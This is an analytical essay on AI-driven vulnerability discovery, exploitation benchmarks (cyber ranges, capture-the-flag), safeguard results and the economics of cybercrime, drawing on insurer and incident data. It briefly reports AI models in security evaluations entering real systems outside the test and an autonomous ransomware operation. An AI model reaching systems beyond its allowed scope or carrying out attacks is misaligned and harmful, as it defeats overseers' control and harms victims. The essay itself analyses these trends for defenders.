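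Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, was suspicious of the programme's early numbers for a different reason: almost none of the flaws had a patch, and Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic says it withholds details until users have had time to update. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in its ledger so that others can later confirm it existed. This partly answers the objection, and will answer more of it as the disclosure periods end.

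The cost of finding a flaw with AI has fallen quickly, at least in one test by Xint, a company that sells AI flaw-finding. Its *The falling cost of a hack* describes testing seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. None of the models had seen the flaw in training. None could find it in May 2026, but one found it in July for $43, and one found it in September for about $4, in 13 minutes. Xint already knew the flaw was there. An attacker would not, so the cost of discovering a new flaw must also include the searches that find nothing. Even so, a roughly tenfold fall in two months matters to anyone who was relying on the expense to deter attackers.

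### Turning a flaw into an exploit

Most bugs are never exploited. A program may crash without giving an attacker any control, or an outsider may be unable to reach the faulty code. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos Preview could exploit the flaws it found in operating systems and browsers when a user directed it to. It also built an exploit for wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificate a browser checks to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. wolfSSL's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

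In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reports that the model completed 73% of expert-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete any at that level before April 2025. Anthropic quotes XBOW, a company whose product tests web applications by attacking them, as calling the model a "significant step up over all existing models" on XBOW's own set of web exploits. Mythos Preview also led two academic benchmarks of exploit-writing, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

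Attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck has traced to Anthropic. Garrity, who did the tracing, thinks this is evidence against the idea of a new era. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because attackers use only a small fraction of published flaws in any case, and these 442 are the ones that defenders found and reported, often with a fix ready. The list would not include flaws that attackers find with similar tools.

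### Carrying an attack through a network

The AI Security Institute uses simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to measure how well a model can spread from one machine to the rest of a network. Its first range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from scouting to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second range built around industrial equipment, but The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version later cleared both.

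Those networks were weakly defended. For its hardest range, Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, followed many recommended defensive practices and did not plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the times and costs.

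| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes in twelve runs rule out, at the 95% level, a true success rate below about 78% on this network. How the result carries over to a real company is less clear. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that nobody was watching the network for intruders, a set-up error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the public version's safeguards. A real security team might notice an intruder that spends 15 hours trying things.

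During security evaluations over the summer, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real systems outside the test, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords, so these incidents are better evidence of persistence than of skill at finding flaws.

The AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since beaten that trend. Doubling every eight months multiplies the length by about 2.8 a year, and doubling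 every 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. The estimate rests on few models, but the institute found that leaving out any one of them kept the pre-Mythos figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

### How soon everyone has it

Safeguards currently keep most users away from these abilities in commercial models. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 offensive-security tasks. For an ordinary user, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. Vetted defenders got past the safeguards on four. For vetted professionals hired to attack their own clients' systems, the safeguards blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did without safeguards.

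Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its restrictions, so the defenders' head start lasts only as long as open-weight models trail closed ones. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) tested American and Chinese models, found meaningful offensive ability in both, and describes the rest of the world as closing the gap quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated the lag in general ability at roughly four to eight months. If cyber skills follow the same pattern, open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos Preview sometime between August and December 2026. The exact months are uncertain, because the lag in cyber skills may differ from the lag in general ability.

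### More flaws on the public record

Most publicly disclosed flaws receive a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new CVEs in 2026 by early November, a pace that would bring the year's total to about 109,000. Jerry Gamblin, a researcher who keeps statistics on the list, counted about 40,000 in 2024 and 48,000 in 2025.

It is hard to establish how much of the increase comes from AI. Anthropic's 442 CVEs make up about 0.5% of the year's total, which is VulnCheck's main argument that the programme has underdelivered. But that count excludes flaws found with other models, flaws found with Claude but not credited to it, and nearly all the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed in their own products. The partners' 129,000 verified flaws outnumber all the CVEs published worldwide this year, so most of them can't have received a CVE number.

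If CVEs had grown by 20% this year, as they did last year, there would have been about 50,000 by early November. The actual total was about 44,000 higher. That excess, a little under half the total, is a crude upper limit on what AI could have added on top of ordinary growth. Some of it must reflect how CVE numbers are assigned rather than what AI has found. Since 2024, for instance, the Linux kernel's developers have given a CVE number to almost any bug fix that could conceivably affect security.

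Software makers' accounts also point to the higher figure. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had described large vendors fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel project patching more than a thousand in one month. Officials had not then seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI tools, though it thought the methods were familiar, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*.

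### Sparse or dense

A record number of fixes is good news only if it leaves noticeably fewer flaws behind. In a 2014 lecture, *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*, the security researcher Dan Geer asked whether software flaws are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, each fix makes the next attack harder, but if they are dense, attackers who lose one flaw can easily find another. Geer suspected they were sparse enough for the US government to buy every flaw on the market, at ten times the going price if necessary, and publish them all. Schneier raised the same question that year in an *Atlantic* article about whether spies should report the flaws they find.

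In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla checked whether reports of flaws in several operating systems tailed off as each version aged, as they should if the supply were running out. He found no clear evidence that they did. Since publishing a flaw also helps attackers, he doubted that looking for flaws was worth the effort.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter used cleaner data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They traced every flaw reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years to the release that introduced it, which let them separate flaws in the original code from those added by later changes. Reports of original flaws slowed significantly over the period, but the first half of them took more than two and a half years to be reported, and 62% of all the flaws in the study dated from the original code.

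The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla used a public database with imprecise dates for flaws, which could easily have hidden a slow decline. OpenBSD's developers also give security unusual priority, so OpenBSD is about the most likely place to find depletion.

Mythos Preview's find in OpenBSD complicates the favourable case too. The 27-year-old flaw dates from about 1999, so it was in the code through most of the years that Ozment and Schechter studied and for two decades after. The decline they measured was real, but it was a decline in what the people and tools of that time could find. The same thing happened in Firefox over a much shorter period. The older Claude model's finds dwindled in Firefox 148, but a better model then found over ten times as many, so the dwindling did not show that the browser was nearly clean.

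The number of flaws left to find therefore depends on who is looking, and each new generation of model can find more. Anthropic's count of candidate flaws in open-source software shows no sign of levelling off yet. It rose by about 3,000 from May to early September and by nearly 12,000 in the next two months, though the acceleration is partly an artefact because Anthropic updates the list in irregular batches and keeps adding projects. Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. That seems plausible for a browser with a large paid security team, and the thin results from curl also fit.

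### When two people find the same flaw

Rediscovery, in which two parties find the same flaw independently, gives a more direct measurement. Suppose a program has N flaws and one group of searchers finds n of them at random. Any flaw that a second group finds then has a chance of n/N of being among the first group's finds. Write r for that chance, and

N = n / r

If separate searches rarely find the same flaws, that implies a large pool of flaws. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by tagging some and counting how many of the next catch have tags.

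*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied a private stockpile of just over 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and publish about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris, studied more than 4,300 flaws from browsers, Android and an encryption library, and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. By the formula, the RAND estimate implies a pool about 18 times as large as a year's public finds, and the *Taking Stock* range implies a pool five to seven times as large as a year's public finds.

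Differences between the studies' samples explain much of the gap. Exploits in a private stockpile are chosen for their quality and are probably hard to find, whereas many researchers look for browser bugs and compete for the same rewards. RAND also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate would mean losing about 13% a year, so the studies' results may be closer than their headline figures. Both studies probably underestimate the total number of flaws, because some flaws are easier to find than others and two groups will overlap on the easy ones however many harder ones remain.

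There is little data on how often AI tools find flaws that others have also found. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 of its open-source findings as duplicates, up from two in September. That is 4.4% of all its candidates, but many of those may be duplicates that nobody has examined yet. It is nearly 23% of the 7,349 findings with an entry in the public ledger. Neither figure is a clean rediscovery rate, because some duplicates may be the same Claude finding logged twice, and much of the increase since September came from a batch update. Garrity's earlier count is smaller but easier to interpret. Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them, and the ledger then listed 202 flaws as fixed. If the 18 are among the 202, that is 9% of the fixed flaws in well under a year.

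I expect separate searchers to find the same flaws more often than in the older studies, because AI makes their searches more alike. Human researchers have different training and hunches, but two people who run the same model over the same code search in much more similar ways, and different models learn from much the same material. This also makes the fish-in-a-lake estimate unreliable, because the overlap depends more on how similar the searchers are than on how many flaws exist.

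More rediscovery has two opposing effects on losses. One is that a secret stockpile loses value faster, as the table shows for a holder who never adds to it.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still secret after 1 year | Still secret after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 94% | 75% |
| 20% (Herr and co-authors, upper figure) | 80% | 33% |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 50% | 3% |

An intelligence agency or criminal group that holds a zero-day would then have less reason to save it and more reason to use it soon and widely. That could mean more attacks in the short run, though fewer old zero-days would remain secret in the long run.

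The other effect is on flaws that defenders have found but not yet fixed. Once criminals have a model as good as a Glasswing partner's, they can find the same flaws on their own, including the thousands that have been reported and are still waiting for a patch.

Higher rediscovery also undoes Rescorla's pessimism. Let p be the chance that attackers would have found a flaw anyway, Z the losses if they did so while nobody else knew, and D the losses from publishing it, as attackers go after users who are slow to patch. Finding and fixing the flaw reduces losses if

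p × Z > D

If a secret attack would cost ten times as much as the attacks that follow publication, the search is worthwhile whenever p is above 10%, so it is worthwhile at 20% but not at 5.7%. p should cover the flaw's whole remaining life, which strengthens the case for searching. Leaving flaws alone is unwise when attackers also have good models.

### Old flaws and new code

If programmers add b flaws a year, and searchers find and fix a fraction d of the existing stock each year, the stock settles at b/d, where additions and fixes balance. Faster search raises d and so lowers the stock, but once the stock settles again, searchers are back to finding b flaws a year, however good their tools are.

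Suppose a program gains 100 flaws a year and the search for them has been slow, with d at 0.1. The program holds 1,000 flaws, and people find 100 of them a year. AI then raises d tenfold. The last two columns assume that the inflow of new flaws doubles at the same time.

| | Found, inflow 100 | Found, inflow 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | |
| Year 1 | 669 | 706 |
| Year 2 | 309 | 386 |
| Year 3 | 177 | 268 |
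| Year 5 | 110 | 209 |
| Flaws left after year 5 | 106 | 205 |

This year's surge in CVEs could be a one-time clearing of flaws from old code, like the first row after AI arrives. If so, the counts should fall back within a few years. In the example, the stock of flaws drops by about 80% even if the inflow doubles. But this depends on two generous assumptions. One is that every flaw is fixed once found, which is far from true, given the wait for patches. The other is that AI's ability to find flaws jumps only once. If each new model raises d again, or finds flaws that no earlier tool could, the clearing starts over.

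AI is also writing much of the new code. Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, found that about 44% of AI code-generation tasks introduced a security weakness, according to The Hacker News. This does not show that AI writes less secure code than human programmers do, since there is no figure for humans on the same tasks. Volume may matter more than quality, because a programmer who ships five times as much code with the same number of flaws per line adds five times as many flaws. But AI tools can also check code before release, and flaws fixed then do not add to the stock of flaws in released software.

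### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Anthropic argued at the launch of Glasswing that early access could give defenders a "durable advantage". The owner of a program can search it before anyone else has seen it, has the design documents, and can stop once the flaws are fixed. An attacker starts later and has to find a flaw the owner missed. If the owner's model is as good as the attacker's, fewer and fewer flaws should remain for the attacker to find.

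In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software. Over roughly the same spring, maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The companies had paid staff to make the repairs, while some of the open-source maintainers were volunteers, and some volunteers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic has since shifted its help towards fixing flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*) and announced $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). A person still has to approve every patch that Claude Security proposes, according to The Next Web (2026). This is sensible while AI-written patches can introduce new problems, but it limits how quickly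 flaws can be fixed.

Some of the money will go to designs that close off whole classes of attack. The most thorough is formal proof, in which a computer checks, line by line, a mathematical demonstration that a program can never do certain things, such as read memory it shouldn't. A proof leaves no flaws of that type to find, so whether such flaws are sparse or dense no longer matters for the code it covers. The obstacle was the labor involved. A team in Australia proved the correctness of seL4, an operating-system core of under 10,000 lines, in 2009, and the work took about 20 person-years. AI has become very good at writing proofs, so the labor required is falling. A proof still covers only the properties that someone thought to state, and it assumes that the hardware works correctly.

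Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks attackers will gain more than defenders, at least for now, an argument Martin reported in September. Attackers face mostly technical obstacles, which AI removes. Defenders have to get permission, avoid breaking systems that customers depend on, and persuade colleagues to spend money. An AI that can rewrite a hospital's network in a minute doesn't help if the hospital won't let it. I would guess that Chismon is right about the next year or two for most organisations, but wrong about the largest software makers, which control their own code and can push updates straight to users.

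The argument that AI will favor defenders does not extend to unmaintained software. Anthropic's dashboard shows no response from maintainers to about 29% of the flaws the company has reported. Some of those reports are recent and some projects patch without replying, but others no doubt went to people who stopped working on the code years ago. A defender who finds a flaw in abandoned code can do little more than warn users, while an attacker who finds it has a zero-day that nobody will ever patch. The same is true of routers and factory controllers whose makers have dropped support or gone out of business. Newer products often contain these old components without their owners knowing, so a flaw in one component can expose many firms at once, long after the best-funded software has become hard to break.

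## How cheaper attacks change who gets attacked

Even a flaw that nobody will ever patch is useless to a criminal if exploiting it costs more than the victims would pay. This has protected many badly defended organisations, whose software is too obscure, or whose funds are too small, to justify an expert's time. AI cuts the time an expert needs, but it does much less to reduce the cost of collecting and hiding the money. A criminal's choice of victims depends on both.

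### The attacker's sum

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, set out the calculation for a criminal who cares only about money:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The last term is a fixed cost, which the attacker pays once regardless of the number of victims, so it favours attacks on software with many users. An application with 10,000 users is cheaper to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers usually prefer the popular one. The exception is a very rich target, such as a bank, because one successful attack on it can earn back the whole cost. Attackers could rarely tailor attacks to each of millions of victims, because tailoring took human work.

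This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the effect of a lower fixed cost. Suppose each user of a product is a small organisation, and an attack on one has a 0.5% chance of earning $20,000 and otherwise earns nothing. The attacker expects to earn $100 per user. Breaking in, sorting through the files and collecting any money costs $50 per user, which leaves an expected $50 per user before the fixed cost.

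| | Popular product | Niche product |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected profit before fixed cost | $50 million | $50,000 |
| Fixed cost with human experts | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Value with human experts | $49 million | −$150,000 |
| Fixed cost with AI | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Value with AI | about $50 million | $45,000 |

A 40-fold fall in the fixed cost adds 2% to the value of attacking the popular product, but it makes attacking the niche product profitable instead of loss-making. The minimum number of users that makes a niche product worth attacking falls from 4,000 to 100.

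If the cost of attacking each user rose from $50 to more than $100, neither product would be worth attacking, however low the fixed cost. AI can also reduce the cost per user or increase what the attacker gains from each victim. Carlini and colleagues tested language models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95% of its results were correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, and less than 70% of its results were correct. The models cost $60 to $100 to run and the scanner $1.50, but the price of running models has since fallen a lot.

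When Carlini and colleagues wrote in May 2025, models could find simple flaws in obscure software but could not match human experts on well-defended systems. Models no longer have that limit, so their argument now also covers popular software. AI's mistakes could matter more to criminals than Carlini and colleagues expected. They reasoned that a 10% failure rate would cut an attack's value by only 10%, which is true of income, but profit could fall much further. An attack with $50,000 in income and $40,000 in fixed costs would lose half its profit if a tenth of its attempts failed.

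### Why most people escape

Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley explained in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010) why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Some attacks take almost no extra effort for each additional victim, but others take work every time. Attackers who must work for each victim reach far fewer people, so they must earn far more than average from each. That works only if wealth is concentrated and they can see who has it. But when wealth is concentrated, few people have more than the average. In a Pareto distribution where the richest fifth own four-fifths of everything, only about 10% do, so these attackers ignore the other 90%, including people with weak passwords.

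Dinei Florêncio and Herley added in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that an attack has to be profitable on average across all the attacker's targets, including those where it fails. Suppose one shop in 500 would pay $20,000 to recover its files, the rest would pay nothing, and attackers can't tell which is which. Each attempt then earns $40 on average. If an attempt costs $50, nobody attacks any of the shops, including the one that would have paid.

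AI weakens both protections. It lowers the cost of each attempt, and it can read accounts, news and stolen files to work out who can pay.

Fixed costs also explain why criminals keep using old exploits. Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams's model in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker* predicted that mass attackers would use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. Records of about two million attack signatures fitted all three predictions. An attacker with a working exploit gains from a new one only through the extra victims it reaches. If a new exploit would add 2,000 victims at $50 each, it is worth $100,000, so the attacker would keep the old one if the new one cost $200,000 but switch if it cost $5,000.

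Easier discovery should make criminals adopt new flaws faster, but they have little reason to look for new flaws while the old ones still give them more victims than they can handle. This makes it harder to forecast how quickly they will adopt new flaws.

### Many small victims or a few large ones

Cheaper attacks could change losses in two opposite ways. In a simple model, attackers hit 1,000 firms a year, and the firms' losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, ranging from $1 million to $10 billion. Attackers leave smaller firms alone because the payments would not cover the cost of attacking them.

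If AI cuts the cost per target tenfold, firms a tenth the size become worth attacking. If AI instead helps less skilled groups break into large, well-defended firms, the number of losses above $1 billion might double while everything else stays the same.

| | Incidents a year | Median loss | Total losses | Losses above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | $2 million | $9.2 billion | 0.9 a year |
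| Attackers add smaller firms | 10,000 | $200,000 | $11.5 billion | 0.9 a year |
| Attackers reach more large firms | 1,001 | $2 million | $11.5 billion | 1.8 a year |

Total losses rise by 25% whether attacks spread to smaller firms or large firms become easier to break into. An insurer of small businesses would face ten times as many claims in the first case and see no change in the second. In incident records, a spread to smaller firms should show up as many more incidents with a lower typical cost. Easier access to large firms would barely change the number of incidents and would show up only in a few very expensive cases.

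*After Mythos*, published by the insurer Coalition in April 2026, argues that the scarce skill was turning a crash into an attack that works reliably against modern defences, not finding flaws. If AI does that work, a mid-sized manufacturer, a regional hospital or a municipal utility becomes worth attacking, because the proceeds no longer have to justify weeks of skilled labour. People who could copy exploits but not adapt them would also become more dangerous. Coalition thinks the weakest attackers gain more than the best ones. That points mainly to more mid-sized incidents, although Coalition thinks the tail of the loss distribution probably gets heavier too.

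Groups not known for writing exploits could already attack large firms. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) describes the August 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, for which a group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters took credit. People linked to that name are better known for tricking help-desk staff than for technical skill. The carmaker stopped production for five weeks and reported a pre-tax loss of £485 million. The attack cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 organisations. Such groups did not need AI that finds software flaws to cause one of the largest cyber losses on record, but it would give them another way in.

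### What AI has not made cheap

According to Coalition, even when AI supplies the technical skill, criminals still have to be willing to commit the crime, choose their targets sensibly, hide their identity, and turn the proceeds into money they can spend. Cryptocurrency exchanges check their customers' identities, and investigators can trace payments on public ledgers.

Attackers' labour may be the tightest limit at the moment. Guy Segal, who runs the Israeli incident-response firm Sygnia, told Reuters that when an American company agreed in October to pay a ransomware gang, the gang replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently" (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026). This is one anecdote from a man whose firm sells help to victims, but it is consistent with the earlier example, in which the popular product yields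 5,000 paying victims and the niche product yields five. A gang that can handle 50 victims at a time has no reason to attack the niche product until patches or rival gangs leave it too few victims among the popular product's users. When labour is short, most of the newly profitable targets can therefore go unattacked.

AI could also do the gang's work. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) describes a ransomware operation, documented by the security firm Sysdig in July, that ran without a human operator from the first scouting to the destruction of data. It fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. It also encrypted 1,342 configuration records with a key that nobody could recover, so a victim who paid would have got nothing back. Gangs depend on victims believing that they will recover their data if they pay, and careless automation would damage that belief for all gangs.

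Ransoms have already been getting harder to collect. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and about $814 million in 2024, a fall of 35%. For the following year, Verizon found that 69% of victims did not pay. A lower chance of payment reduces the profit per victim, so attackers need more victims to cover their fixed costs. Victims' losses do not fall by the same proportion, because a factory that refuses to pay still has to rebuild its systems. Attackers' income is therefore a poor guide to how much victims lose.

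Attackers face a greater threat from the police when their attacks are large or conspicuous. After the DarkSide gang's ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the US East Coast in 2021, the US government seized most of the bitcoin ransom, and DarkSide announced that it was closing. Coalition similarly argues that mass exploitation attracts investigators and prompts defenders to patch, so attackers can no longer use the flaw before they have earned much from it. Both considerations give attackers a reason to prefer medium-sized victims to very large ones. They matter less to hackers who work for governments, who don't need the money and have little to fear from foreign police.

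Resilience cites figures from Check Point, a security company, in which the ten largest ransomware groups accounted for 71% of the victims named on leak sites in early 2026, up from 57% in the third quarter of 2025. If AI were letting many new gangs into the business, the established ones should be losing share. The evidence is imperfect, because leak sites mostly name victims who have not paid. Big gangs also rent their tools to outsiders who do the break-ins, so newcomers may be working under the established gangs' names.

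### How many attacks

Insurers' claims data mostly end before the autumn of 2026, when attacks seem to have risen sharply, so the newest evidence comes from firms that help victims. Reuters surveyed 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms about what they saw in October.

| Firm | Change in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | tripled |
| Kroll | up 72% |
| Arctic Wolf, eSentire, Veeam | up about two-thirds each |
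| LevelBlue | up 60% |
| Rapid7 | up 41% |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | up 27% |
| Sophos, Huntress | flat |

Most of these firms compared October with the same month of 2025, and the median rise was a little over 60%. Cisco's count was more than double its average for 2026. Other firms reported requests for help, which tripled at the cloud-security company Wiz and rose fivefold at GuidePoint Security. Requests exaggerate the rise because a victim turned away by one firm may call others, and each firm counts the call. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had from January to June.

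These firms earn more when companies are frightened, so the ones that saw no surge deserve some extra weight. Huntress mainly protects smaller businesses, where a rise in attacks on small victims should be most visible. Its flat count may mean that the rise hasn't happened, or that its customers were protected well enough to stop the attacks. Sophos's count was flat too, but its billable hours rose by 23%, so the average case took longer.

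Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026) reports that clients of Marsh, an insurance broker, had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large if the underlying rate had stayed the same, though Marsh may have gained clients in between. Marsh attributed a "significant number" of the incidents to AI, but brokers earn commission when worried clients buy policies.

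In November, the UK's NCSC, which has no commercial interest in the threat, reported a rise in AI-driven attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes the attackers' methods. They are using software built for authorised security testers, in which an AI agent plans and carries out the steps of a break-in. They run it on cheap open models, or on commercial models they access through illicit resellers. One such tool was reportedly behind the compromise of the European Commission in October. The agency gave no count of incidents, so its statement is evidence that these attacks are increasing, but not of how much.

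The insurers' own figures cover earlier months and disagree with each other. Woods (2026) writes in *AI Is Changing Cybercrime* that Coalition's overall claim frequency was fairly stable from 2022 to 2025. The exception was business email compromise, in which a criminal gets into a work mailbox, often to redirect payments. Those claims became 30% more frequent in late 2025 and were still rising in 2026. Woods, who works for Coalition, thinks AI is contributing because it can now write the lures, steal the logins and search the mailboxes. The main example, an AI-enabled phishing service called EvilTokens, appeared only in February 2026, so it can't explain how the rise began. Coalition sells insurance together with security monitoring, and *After Mythos* ends by arguing for buying both. Coalition's policyholders, more than 110,000 according to its *Risk Intelligence Briefing* (2026), are mostly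 small and medium-sized businesses.

Chubb's American claims became more frequent between 2022 and 2025 among both small and large businesses, and stayed roughly level among medium-sized ones. This pattern fits neither prediction well. Chubb also sells cyber insurance, and its report describes recent claims as a leading indicator of next year's prices, so a rising trend helps it justify charging more.

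Resilience, an insurer whose clients average about $2 billion in revenue, recorded 45.9 claims per 100 policies in the first half of 2026, up from 33.7 a year earlier. Lawsuits over wrongful data collection, such as tracking website visitors without their consent, rose from 7.3% of claims to 16.7%. That works out to more than two-fifths of the increase, and none of these lawsuits required a break-in. Claims were also more frequent in early 2024, at 49.6 per 100 policies, before any of the current AI models existed.

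### What each attack costs

The average cost of a claim at Resilience fell while the number of claims rose. The last column of the table shows the average loss per policy in each half-year, which is the product of the other three columns.

| Half-year | Claims per 100 policies | Claims with a loss | Average loss on those claims | Loss per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 49.6 | 6.3% | $846,000 | about $26,000 |
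| Second half of 2024 | 38.6 | 7.2% | $907,000 | about $25,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 33.7 | 7.3% | $784,000 | about $19,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 40.5 | 6.3% | $477,000 | about $12,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 45.9 | 3.4% | $470,000 | about $7,000 |

The figure in the newest row will rise because many of those claims are still open, but a fall of more than 70% in two years is hard to reconcile with a wave of expensive AI attacks before July 2026. In the latest half-year, Resilience had no business interruption claims and fewer large extortion demands. Extortion still accounted for 73% of its losses, though only 5.8% of its claims.

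A change in how criminals extort money may explain part of the fall. Resilience found that the share of extortion claims in which criminals stole data without locking any systems rose from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second. Good backups don't help against this kind of extortion, but the victim's machines keep running, which avoids the largest cost of a typical ransomware attack. Data theft alone also takes less work per victim, which suits gangs that are short of staff.

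Resilience emphasizes that deception caused 85.3% of its losses in early 2026, up from 17.7% two years before. These percentages exaggerate the change because losses that began with suppliers made up 81.5% of the total in early 2024 and later almost vanished. Attacks on two suppliers, Change Healthcare and the car-dealer software firm CDK Global, contributed to that early 2024 share. In dollars per policy, losses from deception rose by a third, from about $4,700 to $6,300, and were above $9,000 in each of the three half-years in between. Resilience sells security advice along with its policies, and it recommends employee training and payment checks, among other remedies.

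By contrast, Chubb's average US claim from large companies doubled in 2025. Claims from medium-sized companies have also become considerably more expensive. Chubb blames business interruption and the cost of lawsuits. Its average claims are lower in Europe and the UK, largely because data breaches there seldom lead to expensive lawsuits. Litigation in the US may therefore explain as much of the rise as changes in the attacks do.

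The October evidence on severity is limited and mixed. Rapid7 told Reuters that minor intrusions had jumped but severe incidents had not, which is what a spread of cheap attacks would produce. On 29 October, however, thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than twice the cost of the UnitedHealth attack. One theft of that size is weak evidence on whether the tail of the loss distribution has changed, because if losses follow a Pareto tail with an index of 0.8, a loss that breaks the record has a 57% chance of at least doubling it.

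### New flaws or familiar methods

The evidence so far suggests that attackers are using familiar methods faster. Martin quotes the finding in the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw. The AI tools also create a lot of conspicuous network activity, so defenders who are watching can spot them, although the agency warns that later versions may be harder to detect. Marsh describes attackers finding unpatched software, exposed systems and weak logins much sooner than before.

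Resilience found no claim in the first half of 2026 that began with a flaw discovered by a leading AI model, and none from a fully automated attack. Its losses from software flaws came from ordinary failures to patch, such as an internet-facing device that the owner had missed. Software flaws caused 7.0% of its losses, down from 25.2% in late 2024. In Coalition's data, AI's clearest effect is on business email compromise, which involves no software flaw.

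Evidence from the insurer Beazley suggests a larger role for software flaws. *Beazley warns AI sends vulnerability disclosures soaring* (Hughes, 2026) reports the insurer's warning that AI was dramatically increasing the number of disclosed flaws. The share of ransomware cases handled by Beazley's security firm that began with an exploited external service doubled in the third quarter, to 28%. If attacks by every other route stayed level, ransomware attacks that began this way grew about 2.4-fold and total ransomware attacks grew by 19%. Nobody has shown that the flaws involved were new. Beazley sells both insurance and incident response, so it gains from concern about flaws and ransomware.

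The size of the October rise is another reason to doubt that flaws alone explain it. If exploited flaws start 31% of incidents, as in Verizon's data, the number of incidents that start this way would have had to nearly triple to raise the total by 60%.

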